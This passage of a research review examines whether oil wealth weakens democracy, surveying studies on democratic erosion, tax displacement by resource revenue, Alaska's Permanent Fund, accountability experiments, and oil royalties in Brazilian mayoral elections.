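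They also report that oil seems to have helped new democracies consolidate in at least some parts of the world during the wave of democratization that began in the 1970s. They cautiously describe this as a possible "modest resource blessing". It applies to countries such as those in Latin America that had recently left dictatorship, where the main danger was a return to military rule. A country with long-established elections faces less of that danger, so it has less to gain from this protection.

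### The argument about 1980

The best-known statistical dispute in this field concerns dictatorships more than democracies. In 2011 Haber and Menaldo published an analysis of data going back to 1800, in which they compared countries with their own past and found no resource curse. They argued in an early draft from 2007 that the right way to test whether resources undermine democracy is to compare a country with itself before it had them. If a democracy is equally democratic afterwards, they reasoned, it is hard to claim that resources harmed it.

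Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. Haber and Menaldo had examined 53 resource-reliant countries and judged that, as resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in only eight and rise in 19. They saw no clear pattern in the other 26. Andersen and Ross reply that looking only at these countries is like judging a treatment only by the patients who received it. The oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more.

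In a model that lets the effect of oil change around 1980, after the wave of nationalizations, oil income has a negative effect in the later period. The size of the effect depends on the year chosen for the break. With a break in 1980, a rise in oil income of about 2,600 dollars per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, the same rise lowers it by 4.7 points.

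I think Andersen and Ross are more convincing about dictatorships. Their control group is much less informative about established democracies, because the gap opened when other countries democratized faster than the oil producers, and a country that is already democratic cannot democratize. Their chart of long-standing producers follows 11 countries that already had substantial oil income in 1960, including Canada and the United States, which had little room to become more democratic. Comparing such a country with its own past comes closer to answering the right question. Andersen and Ross do not claim otherwise, and they note that other studies find no average effect of oil on democracies.

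Studies that report harm also often measure the level of democracy across all countries, and a negative average can come entirely from the dictatorships. Two examples are Silje Aslaksen's 2010 study and Kristopher Ramsay's 2011 article on natural disasters, the price of oil and democracy. Aslaksen's study, as described by Smith and Waldner, used fixed effects and so avoided the problem that weakened Ross's first result. It estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the value of oil extraction as a share of GDP lowers a country's political rights in the long run by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Ramsay also found a resource curse, using changes in oil income that a country's own politics could not have caused.

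In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries from 10 years before their oil output peaked to 20 years after. Scores on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy showed no trend relative to the other countries in the sample before the peak, but had risen by about 0.09 15 years after it. Among countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 0.13.

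The 36 countries include Norway, Britain, Denmark and the United States, but the average democracy score was only 0.37, so most were far from being democracies. Dropping the five most democratic and four least democratic countries hardly changed the result, so the established democracies do not produce it. Hungary had one of the largest gains, but the end of communism is a more likely reason than the state of its oil fields. Hungary was not among the 13 countries removed because a political event might have coincided with the peak.

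Andersen and colleagues connect their finding to taxation, since a government that loses oil income may have to raise taxes. They cite a 2018 study by Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal, which used new cross-country data on tax and non-tax revenue, as evidence that tax increases tend to prompt demands for accountability. Because the theory concerns government revenue, these data test it more directly than the value of oil output, the only measure available to most of the studies above.

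### Erosion that a yes-or-no code cannot record

Wiens and colleagues code each country as a democracy or not, so their model misses the decline that can come before a breakdown. It would count a country whose president had taken over the courts as a democracy that had survived another year. They report consistent results with Polity's score for limits on the executive, which captures some of this decline.

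Evidence of harm is stronger for poor or young democracies. According to Wiens and colleagues, Ross found in a 2012 book that after 1980 oil made only low-income democracies more likely to fail. Smith and Waldner describe a study of 46 African countries by Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon. Natural resources made little difference to democracy there before 1990, when almost all the countries were undemocratic. Between 1994 and 1998, after a wave of reforms, countries that depended more on resources were more likely to slide back. Their elections were only a few years old, so this resembles a failure to consolidate democracy more than the collapse of an established one.

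Research is divided on whether petroleum revenue weakens checks and balances. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found in 2009 that it does, while two later studies found no significant effect, according to Smith Bravo's doctoral thesis, *Constraining the Executive in Petrostates* (2021). Smith Bravo then tested the question for 156 countries between 1960 and 2014, using V-Dem's measures of how far legislatures and courts constrain the executive.

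The average democracy scored about 0.75 on legislatures and 0.77 on courts. When a democracy's oil income rose by one standard deviation, a large change for that country, both scores fell by about 0.003. Falls of up to about 0.02 for legislatures and 0.014 for courts are within the margins of error. In civilian dictatorships, the score for courts fell by about 0.026. Smith Bravo also found no effect in democracies on the media, political parties or how widely leaders consult.

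This is the most direct evidence on erosion among these studies, and it suggests that oil does not typically wear down democratic institutions. But because the model also controls for regime type, it counts most of the fall in legislative and judicial constraints during a democratic breakdown as an effect of the regime change, not of oil. If oil does its damage by helping elected leaders end democracy, the model would miss much of that damage.

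Bergougui and Murshed's *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus* is less reassuring. Using five V-Dem measures, it found that oil wealth harmed democracy across its full sample of 95 developing countries between 1932 and 2014. Because the sample mixes democracies with dictatorships and leaves out rich countries, the result has little bearing on Norway and is more relevant to the countries discussed with concern by Ross and by Jensen and Wantchekon.

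Both V-Dem datasets end in 2014, before Guyana's oil boom. Guyana has recently become less democratic, and a cross-country study that includes these years could easily attribute the decline to oil. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll used interviews as well as indicators and concluded that oil has not driven the decline, which they blame on winner-take-all elections and deep ethnic divisions.

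## Does resource money replace ordinary taxes?

Oil money can weaken accountability through taxation only if it leads governments to tax their citizens less than they otherwise would. Researchers can check this from budget data without measuring democracy. Most estimate an offset, the number of percentage points of GDP by which other revenue falls for each extra point of resource revenue. An offset of 1 would mean that other revenue falls by as much as resource revenue rises, and an offset of 0 would mean that it doesn't fall at all.

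### How much other revenue does oil displace?

Thornton, Bornhorst and Gupta (2008), in *Natural Resource Endowments, Governance, and the Domestic Revenue Effort*, studied 30 oil and gas producers and estimated that lower revenue from ordinary taxes offset about 20 per cent of resource revenue. The version published in 2009 gives 19 per cent. According to Chachu (2020), in *Domestic revenue displacement in resource-rich countries*, they used data for 1992 to 2005, held foreign grants constant, and compared each country with its own past.

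If resource revenue rises from 5 to 25 per cent of GDP, other revenue falls by 20 × 0.19 = 3.8 points. Other revenue that started at 15 per cent of GDP, about the average in the study, would end at 11.2, and total revenue would rise from 20 to 36.2 per cent. Relative to GDP, citizens would pay about a quarter less and the government would have about 80 per cent more to spend.

The eventual loss may be larger, because tax systems change slowly. Chachu reran the analysis with the original data and found an immediate loss of 0.156, with 0.354 of any change carrying over into the following year. The yearly losses are 0.156, 0.055, 0.020 and so on, which add up to 0.156 / (1 − 0.354) = 0.24. Thornton and colleagues' long-run figure was 0.32.

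Causation could also run the other way, since a government that struggles to collect taxes may try harder to get money from oil. To deal with this, Chachu extended the data to 77 countries, including 47 with little or no oil. Chachu also used world prices, as Caselli and Tesei did, to predict each country's oil revenue from the oil price and its 2008 oil output. The estimated offset was 0.24, but the margin of error runs from about zero to nearly 0.5.

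An oil boom also raises GDP, so taxes can shrink as a share of GDP even when nobody's tax bill has changed. Suppose the non-oil economy produces 100 and pays 15.8 in tax, and the state collects all the income from oil. If oil grows from 5 to 25 per cent of GDP, GDP rises from 105.3 to 133.3, and the same taxes fall from 15 to 11.8 per cent of it. That fall of 3.2 points is most of the 3.8 in the earlier example. Thornton and colleagues also divided other revenue by non-oil GDP, and Chachu reports that this made no significant difference to the main results. Even so, part of any offset measured against total GDP may reflect the larger GDP rather than lower taxes.

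### Which taxes fall, and why?

Crivelli and Gupta (2014), in *Resource blessing, revenue curse?*, used new data on 35 resource-rich countries from 1992 to 2009 and found an offset of about 0.3. On that estimate, the country in the example would lose ordinary tax revenue worth 6% of GDP instead of 3.8%. They found that most of the loss came from taxes on goods and services, especially value added tax (VAT), and a smaller part from corporate tax. Nearly everyone pays VAT, but in small amounts that shops include in their prices, so citizens may notice a cut in VAT less than a cut in income tax. This matters if lower taxes are supposed to make citizens less watchful.

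In *The illusory leader*, McGuirk proposes that leaders with resource money lighten the tax burden to reduce demands for accountability, not simply because they need less revenue. In opinion surveys from 15 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, people thought the state enforced taxes less strictly where resource rents were higher. McGuirk links this belief to weaker demand for open and honest elections. The effects were stronger close to national elections.

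The timing suggests that politics affects tax collection, since a government's need for money does not fall just before a vote. But a government that only wanted to please voters would do the same, whether or not it feared scrutiny. The surveys recorded what people believed about enforcement, not what tax officials did. *Good institutions and tax revenue outcomes in resource-rich countries* (Chachu, 2021) cites a 2016 study by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan that found a similar pattern before elections in young democracies.

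### What American states do with an extra dollar

Most of the countries in these studies are not rich democracies, so the American states, which have similar institutions and reliable accounts, are a useful comparison. Alexander James's draft *U.S. State Fiscal Policy and Natural Resources* (2013) begins with a model of a benevolent government that weighs its citizens' private spending against public services. If a windfall will last, this government cuts taxes by 1 / (1 + α) dollars for each extra dollar, where α is the weight citizens put on public services.

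If α is 0.15, public services take about 13 per cent of all spending, close to the average state's spending as a share of personal income. The government then uses 87 cents of each extra dollar to cut taxes and spends the other 13, because citizens would divide the money the same way. If the windfall is one-off and citizens care equally about the present and the future, the government saves 50 cents of each dollar and returns about 43. A tax cut after an oil boom therefore does not prove that a government is trying to escape scrutiny.

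Real states returned much less. The published version of *US State Fiscal Policy and Natural Resources* (James 2015) used 51 years of data and found that an extra dollar of resource revenue brought 25 cents less in other revenue, 43 cents more spending and 32 cents more saving. These figures come from comparing each state with itself over time. James also predicted each state's resource revenue from its oil and gas deposits and world energy prices, for the same reason that Chachu used the oil price. With this method, James found that the states saved most of the money and returned the rest through lower taxes.

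James (2015) adds in a plain-language summary, *Governments of resource rich states lower income taxes and restrict public expenditure*, that the cuts fell mainly on income tax, especially for high earners. Crivelli and Gupta, by contrast, found that VAT fell most.

Dividing by a growing economy is a problem here too. In the draft's estimates based on deposits and prices, the offset was 0.53 when James divided by total personal income and 0.23 when he left out income from the energy industry. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

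The draft also found that states raised other revenue when resource revenue fell, by about as much as they cut it when resource revenue rose. If so, replacement is reversible, and taxpayers become important again when the oil money declines. But this result excludes Alaska, where resource revenue went from under 3 per cent of personal income in 1969 to more than 60 per cent in 1970 and then back to about 7. With Alaska included, the offset disappears. James suggests that a state that starts with very little tax cannot cut it much further.

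### Alaska after the income tax

Alaska voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, a state-owned investment fund to save part of the state's oil income. By 1980 oil income had doubled in a single year and made up 73 per cent of the state's unrestricted revenue, which legislators can spend as they choose, according to the Alaska Legislature's *100 Years of Alaska's Legislature*. The legislature abolished the personal income tax that year and sent taxpayers refunds. It also set up a corporation to manage the fund and raised the share of oil revenue going into it from 25 to 50 per cent.

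Governor Jay Hammond wanted to pay some of Alaska's oil money directly to residents. KTOO's public radio episode *How Alaska decided to give its oil wealth to everyone* describes his worry that politicians would otherwise spend it on pet projects and the well connected. The first dividend law promised each adult 50 dollars for every year of residence since 1959. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* records that the US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982, and that the legislature replaced it with equal payments. The first cheques, for 1,000 dollars each, went out that June.

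Alaska still has no state income tax or general sales tax, and it has a recurring dispute about where to find money when oil income is low. In *The top of the waterfall* (2019), the columnist Charles Wohlforth traced the state's budget problems to the decisions of 1980. James's draft opens with a promise by Sarah Palin, a later governor, not to take away the dividend or bring back an income tax. A politician who makes both promises has to rely on oil, savings or spending cuts.

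The fund's latest transfer was about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, and the fund is worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). State revenue still depends partly on the oil price, though. In September 2026 the state announced $115 million for schools from oil revenue that war had pushed up (Smith 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

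Alaska's dividend competes with public services for money. The legislature set this year's payment at 1,000 dollars plus 200 dollars of energy relief for nearly 600,000 people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The total is roughly 720 million dollars. Keithley (2026), who campaigns on this issue, argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that cutting the dividend to fund government hurts families on low and middle incomes most. The arithmetic supports this, since losing 1,000 dollars per person costs a family of four 10 per cent of an income of 40,000 dollars but 1 per cent of an income of 400,000. An income tax would put more of the cost on the second family.

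Alaskans therefore still argue with their government over who pays for it, even though the state doesn't tax their income. The repeal of that tax has also been much harder to undo than James's averages for other states suggest. But Alaska is a weak guide to a national government without taxpayers, because its residents still pay federal taxes and the state receives federal money.

### Do limits on the executive protect the tax system?

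Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, studied 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015. Their main measure was the share of non-resource taxes that comes from taxes on income, profits and capital gains, because these are hard to collect without a capable tax office. This share reflects a state's ability to tax more than the amount it collects, but they report very similar results for non-resource taxes as a share of GDP.

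When they counted all natural resources together, they found no significant effect. They then separated oil, gas, coal and minerals, which come from a few sites that a ruler can control, from farming and forestry, which are spread across the country. Only the first group lowered the tax measure, and the size of the effect depended on limits on the executive, which they scored from 0 (none) to 6:

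effect of one more point of resource wealth = −0.608 + 0.153 × limits on the executive

Resource wealth here means the group's share of the country's total wealth.

| Limits on the executive | Effect on the income tax share (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The loss is statistically significant only at 0 and, weakly, at 1. At 6 the estimate is positive, but the margin of error still includes a loss of about 0.24. For oil alone, the estimate is negative at every point on the scale, but it is not distinguishable from zero in countries with strong limits.

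Masi and colleagues illustrate the result with Nigeria and Indonesia, which both had large oil windfalls in the 1970s under authoritarian rule. Indonesia's non-resource taxes rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2015, while Nigeria's rose from about 3 per cent in the early 1990s to 4 per cent in 2010. The researchers attribute the difference to Indonesia's economic officials, who had some power to restrain its ruler. They also estimate that Nigeria's taxes would have been about 2.5 percentage points of GDP higher without the oil boom that began in 2002. Nigeria had returned to civilian rule by then, so elections alone did not prevent the loss of tax revenue.

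Chachu's 2021 paper gives less reason for optimism about limits on the executive. It covers about 90 countries, measures non-resource tax as a share of GDP, and scores limits from 0 to 7. Each extra point of rents lowers tax by 0.131 points where limits score 0, and this loss shrinks by 0.0171 for each point on the limits scale. The loss is 0.05 points at the average score of 4.7 and 0.01 at the top score, so even the strongest limits do not eliminate it. The protective effect of limits is no longer statistically significant when the data are averaged over five-year periods.

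For an established democracy, with a score at or near the top, Masi and colleagues find no detectable loss of ordinary tax revenue, and Chachu finds a yearly loss too small to matter. Both studies rely mainly on differences between weaker and stronger states, and neither looks separately at democracies that became very rich in oil.

### How close do democracies come to fiscal independence?

The table applies the main offsets to the 20-point rise from the earlier example and to a rise from zero to 7.3 per cent of GDP. The 7.3 per cent figure is Norway's average resource income in the data of Wiens and colleagues, the highest of any democracy there.

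| Estimate | Offset | Tax loss, 20-point rise | Tax loss, 7.3-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Chachu, using oil prices | 0.24 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Crivelli and Gupta | 0.30 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Thornton and colleagues, long run | 0.32 | 6.4 | 2.3 |

A rich democracy that collects 35 per cent of GDP in other revenue would still collect about 33 per cent after the smaller rise. At an offset of 0.3, its resource revenue would have to reach about 117 per cent of GDP before its other revenue fell to zero. No country could earn that, and the relationship is surely not linear throughout, but the figure illustrates how partial the replacement is. Few democracies come close to fiscal independence from taxpayers, because few have large rents and those that do have mostly added the money to their tax revenue.

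Poorer democracies with large rents are more exposed. In the first example, oil revenue is 25 per cent of GDP, while the government's entire budget before the boom was 20 per cent. The government could have stopped taxing and kept every existing programme. If it follows the average pattern, it spends or saves most of the new money and still collects 11.2 per cent of GDP from other sources. Citizens' tax bills fall by about a quarter, but the share of government revenue that comes from these other sources falls from 75 per cent to 31 per cent.

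## Do citizens watch a government less closely when they are not taxed?

Lower taxes weaken accountability only if people who pay less tax also watch how the government spends money less closely. Researchers have tested this by taking small sums from people as a "tax", by telling people where a budget came from, and by comparing people whom a real government taxed or paid with people it did not. People who have just handed over money tend to punish misuse more readily. But the effect is modest and appears more in actions that require little of people than in those that require more, and some large studies found no effect.

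Few of the people in these studies lived in an established democracy. Most lived in Uganda, Ghana, Indonesia, Peru, Algeria or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Ghana, Indonesia and Peru hold competitive elections, but their democracies were young, and the other three countries were not democracies. Only two groups, American online workers and elderly Alaskans, closely resemble the voters this report is about.

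### Taking the money first

Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, ran a game in three poor neighbourhoods of Kampala, Uganda, in which 296 people played "citizens". Each citizen was paired with a "leader" who divided 1,000 shillings, about 40 US cents, between the two. In the tax version, the citizen received a wage of 1,000 shillings, and the researchers took half of it, doubled it and gave it to the leader. In the grant version, the citizen received 500 shillings and the researchers gave the leader 1,000 directly.

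In both versions, the citizen had 500 shillings and the leader had 1,000 when the leader made the decision. The only difference was that in one version, some of the leader's money had briefly belonged to the citizen. After the decision, the citizen could pay 100 shillings to make the leader lose 400. The citizen gained only satisfaction from doing this, because the two would not play together again.

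Martin recorded the smallest payment that each citizen would accept without punishing the leader. The average was 408 shillings in the grant version and about 460 in the tax version, a rise of 12.7 per cent. Among men aged 20 or over who had recently earned wages, it rose 29.8 per cent, from 362 to 470. Martin expected this group to react most strongly because its members had the most experience of paying tax. Teenagers, who made up almost half the sample, hardly reacted.

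Martin explains the result by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. People who have paid no tax see any public service as a gain, whereas taxpayers need the service just to get back to where they started. In Martin's model, a citizen punishes the government when

β × (loss the citizen feels) > c

where β is how much the citizen cares about punishing bad leaders and c is what it costs to do so. Suppose β is 1, c is 10, and losses count double. The government has 10 to spend on each citizen, but spends 4 and steals 6. Untaxed citizens miss a gain of 6 and do nothing. Citizens who paid the 10 in tax are now 6 worse off, which feels like 12, so they act.

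In the model, tax makes little difference to people with a very high β, because they already punish small abuses. In the game, too, the effect was smaller among the most demanding players. So if voters in an established democracy are already demanding, no longer paying tax may change their behaviour less than it would in Uganda.

Another explanation is that people apply a stricter standard of fairness to tax money. Martin tested this on 649 people in Kampala by letting an observer who had paid nothing punish the leader. Observers demanded no more from the leader when the money came from a tax than when it came from a grant, and Martin concluded that fairness was not the cause. However, the experiment tested only a bystander's standard, and being taxed may still change the taxpayer's own.

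### Does the citizen have to earn the money?

Nobody in Martin's game had worked for the wage. *Accountability and taxation* (Sjursen 2023), an article from the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway, describes a similar game with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. A leader and a citizen each sorted pictures for five minutes, and the leader then controlled a shared fund of 2 dollars. The leader could keep the money or invest any part of it in a common pool. The pool grew by half, and the two players split it equally. The citizen could pay 5 cents to reduce the leader's earnings by 50 cents.

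Sjursen varied whether the fund came from the players' work and whether the players held the money before a 50 per cent tax moved it into the fund. The table shows the change in 739 citizens' willingness to punish, compared with a fund that came from neither work nor tax.

| Source of the fund | Change (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Earned, but paid straight to the leader | 0.04 | 0.11 |
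| Unearned, held by the players, then taxed | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Earned, held by the players, then taxed | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Sjursen concludes that tax raises citizens' demands when they have both earned and held the money. Only that combination had a statistically significant effect, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level (p = 0.058). But the margins of error are wide enough that holding the money could account for most of the effect by itself, so the data do not show that earning it is necessary.

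If it matters whether citizens hold the money before it is taxed, the way a government collects its taxes matters too. Employers in many rich democracies deduct income tax before paying wages, which is closest to the case in the table with the 0.04 figure. Sjursen suggests that governments wanting more watchful citizens should collect the tax after wages are paid. VAT may also mobilize citizens much less than direct taxes do, as de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*. If so, the fall in VAT that Crivelli and Gupta found would reduce watchfulness only a little, and the American states' cuts to income tax would reduce it more.

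Both games measure only what citizens demand. Leaders in the tax versions did not treat citizens significantly better than leaders who had received a windfall. The leaders were ordinary participants who played each partner once, so this result is weak evidence of how politicians who face re-election would behave.

### A sense of ownership

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Owning It* that people must feel public money is theirs before loss aversion can apply to it. This feeling, called psychological ownership, does not depend on legal ownership. An employee may think of the firm's computer as "my computer", for example. Paying tax can create this feeling about a government budget. But people may also feel that they own their country's oil, in which case they would still expect something from a government funded by it.

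The researchers tested this with games in Uganda and Ghana and a national survey in Uganda. In the games, people who felt more ownership of the shared fund punished leaders more. Telling citizens that part of an oil or aid fund belonged to them raised their demands to a level statistically indistinguishable from their demands over taxes. Politicians can try to weaken this sense of ownership. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's reserves "my oil".

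Sjursen compared three sets of games by how much a tax raised the share of the money controlled by the leader that citizens demanded. The increase was 5.4 percentage points in Martin's game, 2.2 points when de la Cuesta and colleagues repeated it, and 4.3 points in the most similar version of Sjursen's own.

A sense of ownership was harder to create in Peru, where mining companies pay fees that the state passes on to local governments. In *Public Resources and Accountability*, Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,950 people in districts that receive this money. They told respondents the size of the municipal budget, described it as coming from either local taxes or mining fees, and encouraged some respondents to think of the money as their own.

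This encouragement slightly raised people's sense of ownership over taxes, but not over mining fees, and only among those who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. These people became more likely to say they would monitor their local government, but no more likely to take part in politics or punish officials.

The researchers also let people send a message to their mayor. Those who heard that the budget came from taxes were more likely to ask for particular benefits rather than public goods. More pressure from taxpayers therefore does not always improve accountability, since a mayor can satisfy such requests with favours. Peru's mining districts are closer to the real case than the games are, because their residents elect local governments funded partly by resource money.

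### Telling people where the budget comes from

Paler (2013) reports the best-known test in *Keeping the Public Purse*. It was part of a public awareness campaign with 1,863 citizens from 93 villages in Blora, an oil and gas district in Indonesia, before local elections in 2010. Campaign workers had one group pay a simulated tax and stressed how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. Within each group, some people also received figures on actual government spending, while the rest received unrelated information.

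Paler's (2012) dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, gives fuller figures. The tax group was 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to send the district head a postcard expressing dissatisfaction. But the tax group did not send more postcards overall or become more willing to take part in politics in other ways.

The spending figures had a much larger effect on opinion. They raised by 44 points the share of people who thought the government had done worse than they expected, and the effect was about equal in both groups. Among people who saw the figures, the windfall group was no more tolerant of misused money than the tax group. The tax affected dissatisfaction mainly when people did not know how the government had spent the money. This is encouraging for established democracies, where auditors and newspapers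 can supply that information. But the tax had also made people more willing to look for it, so untaxed citizens may depend more on others to find it.

Other research in Ghana and Uganda found that citizens were about as willing to demand scrutiny of oil and aid money as of tax money. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, ran identical experiments on large, representative samples in both countries, telling people about money from taxes, oil or aid. Whichever source they heard about, roughly half were willing to sign a petition or donate money to have the funds scrutinized. Another experiment examined what more than 500 members of parliament believed about the three sources.

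The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), offers two explanations. VAT may hide taxes so well that people do not feel they are paying, or people may feel that all public money is theirs. In either case, replacing taxes with oil money would change little in a democracy. But under the first explanation citizens were not watching closely to begin with, while under the second they will watch the oil money too.

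These results are hard to reconcile with another of Martin's experiments, in which people in nine Ugandan districts read about pairs of imaginary officials accused of theft and chose which one to prosecute. They chose officials accused of stealing citizens' taxes 62 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for those accused of stealing donors' money. The method may explain the conflict. Choosing between two officials makes people decide which theft is worse, whereas they can decide whether to sign a petition about oil money without comparing it with taxes. Voters more often face the second kind of decision, which favours the finding of no difference. The Ghana and Uganda surveys also only described the money to people, whereas Martin's and Paler's games took some from them.

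### Reminding people how little they pay

In *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, Kubinec and Milner (2024) studied this question by telling people how good a deal they were getting. They surveyed 9,721 Algerians, recruited through Facebook, between April and July 2019. A protest movement called the Hirak had just forced out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika and was demanding free elections.

The survey asked people what they spent on petrol, taxis or goods subject to VAT, then told them what they would have spent in Tunisia, which it described as a democracy. Petrol that cost 100 dinars in Algeria would have cost about 200 in Tunisia, and the VAT on 100 dinars of shopping would have been 7 dinars instead of 3. Another group learned that their government's reliance on oil revenue had grown. A control group of 2,439 people received none of this information.

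People who received it rated their government's performance more highly, including its record on corruption and public services, but they were not clearly more or less likely to say they would join a protest. This counts against the claim that low taxes make citizens politically passive, since recipients thought better of the government but did not want less of a say in choosing it. The survey was probably large enough to detect a meaningful effect.

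The average combines different reactions from rich and poor. Rich people became less interested in joining the protests after learning about the deal, while poorer people in some cases became more interested. Kubinec and Milner suggest that the two groups reacted differently because the rich wanted institutional reform and the poor wanted a fairer share of the money. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. In Dunning's theory, oil protects democracy by giving the rich less reason to overthrow it. The Algerian rich also became more willing to accept their government, but it was a dictatorship.

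### Real taxes in Congo and real cheques in Alaska

In a 2020 study in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Jonathan Weigel randomized the neighbourhoods in which government collectors registered and taxed property. Sjursen reports that significantly more people in the taxed neighbourhoods attended town hall meetings and submitted evaluations of the government. Because these actions take time, they are stronger evidence than survey answers.

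As Alvarado and colleagues describe Weigel's explanation, residents inferred from the arrival of tax collectors that the state had more money and ability than they had thought, so it was worth asking for something. This explanation has little to do with people wanting their money back. If it is right, a visible oil boom could also make citizens more demanding by showing them that the government is rich. Most of the experiments cannot detect this effect because they change only the source of the budget, whereas in a real boom the budget also grows. It is also less clear that people would learn anything new from a tax bill in an established democracy, where they already know that the state can collect taxes.

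Before Alaska began paying its annual dividend, its Longevity Bonus gave 100 dollars a month, about 550 in 2015 money, to residents aged 65 or over who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. Mahdavi (2019), in *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, studied people who applied for the bonus before the general election of November 1976. Officials did not process applications strictly in order of arrival, so they approved some before the election and others after it, for reasons that had little to do with the applicants' politics.

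Mahdavi matched 448 registered voters to turnout records. Those who got their first payment before the election were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote than those who got it afterwards. Mahdavi argues that the money let people do something they preferred to voting, such as hunting or travelling. By contrast, several studies of cash payments in Latin America found that the payments raised turnout. Mahdavi attributes this to politicians there taking credit for payments that came with conditions, which gave recipients a reason to reward them.

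The drop in turnout is weak evidence that people who pay no tax stop watching the government, although it is large and happened in a place with a free press and strong institutions. Alaska still had an income tax in 1976, so the study measures the effect of receiving money, not of being untaxed. Both groups also expected the bonus and differed only in when it arrived. By Mahdavi's own reasoning, the difference should disappear once everyone has been receiving cheques for a while. A single election among a few hundred elderly voters cannot show whether decades of payments would make voters lose interest in politics.

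## What do windfalls do to elections inside a democracy?

Studies of local elections can test whether real politicians gain when public money comes from somewhere other than taxpayers. Experiments can show what people demand from a government, but they can't answer that question. Comparing towns within one country avoids the differences in constitution, electoral law and national news media that make Norway hard to compare with Venezuela, and it gives researchers hundreds of cases.

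### Offshore oil and Brazilian mayors

*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studies Brazil, where coastal municipalities receive royalties from oil fields far out at sea. It follows 939 municipalities through four mayoral elections from 2000 to 2012.

A 1997 law set the formula for sharing the royalties. If a field produces oil and gas worth 100 million reais in a month, the basic royalty is 5 per cent, or 5 million, and municipalities in the region get 30 per cent of that, or 1.5 million. The municipalities closest to the field share 900,000, those the pipelines cross share 150,000, and the remaining 450,000 goes mostly to neighbouring municipalities. Each municipality's share depends partly on its population. If a field pays more than 5 per cent, the municipalities facing it also get 22.5 per cent of the excess, which officials divide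 using lines drawn out to sea from the coast.

Brazil's oil output more than doubled between 1996 and 2012, and royalties to the median municipality tripled after adjusting for inflation. Bhavnani and colleagues used offshore royalties to predict each municipality's total royalties, because mayors cannot change the coastline, the oil price or the output of the wells. Offshore wells also bring few workers or contracts to most of the towns that receive royalties, since a single port, Macaé, services almost all of the wells. The researchers compared each municipality with itself over time. As a check, they tested whether a town's future royalties predicted re-election, and found that they did not.

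They expected oil money to help incumbents only where institutions were weak. They measured the strength of institutions by the taxes that each municipality collected in 2000 as a share of local GDP, and estimated:

change in the chance of re-election = (0.0198 − 0.0089 × log of the tax share) × change in log royalties

The table applies this formula to a one-standard-deviation rise in log royalties and to a tripling of royalties.

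| Tax collection in 2000 | Share of GDP | Effect of a standard-deviation rise (points) | Effect of a tripling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | about 1.8% | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Average | about 4% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| One standard deviation above average | about 9% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The published figure for the first row is 6.46 percentage points, about 22 per cent of the average re-election rate of 30 per cent. The effect in the last row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Royalties had a detectable effect in municipalities that collected less than about 4 per cent of GDP in taxes, roughly 60 per cent of the sample.

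A one-standard-deviation increase is 4.36 on the log scale, which means multiplying royalties by about 78. It is this large because some towns in the sample received almost nothing and others received fortunes. A tripling of royalties is closer to what the median municipality experienced. Even where tax collection was weak, a tripling would lead to the re-election of only about one extra mayor for every 60 municipalities in each election. The average effect of royalties also shrank significantly over the four elections, though the gap between municipalities with weak and strong tax collection did not clearly narrow.

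### Jobs, campaign money and turnout

Bhavnani and colleagues argue that mayors used the money for clientelism, the exchange of jobs and favours for political support. A mayor can put local organizers on the public payroll, pay for a bigger campaign, and get supporters to the polls. The researchers looked for evidence of each step.

- **Public jobs.** In the municipalities with the weakest tax collection, a 10 per cent rise in royalties raised administrative spending by 0.53 per cent and municipal jobs per resident by 0.25 per cent.
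- **Campaign money.** The same rise was associated with 0.7 per cent more campaign spending by the incumbent's party, but this estimate is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.
- **Turnout.** A standard-deviation rise in royalties raised turnout by 1.5 points, from an average of 86 per cent. Voting is compulsory in Brazil, but the penalties for staying at home are low.

The evidence is strongest for jobs and turnout. Votes for the incumbent's party were also more concentrated in particular places, as one would expect if local organizers delivered them, but the difference between weak and strong municipalities was not significant.

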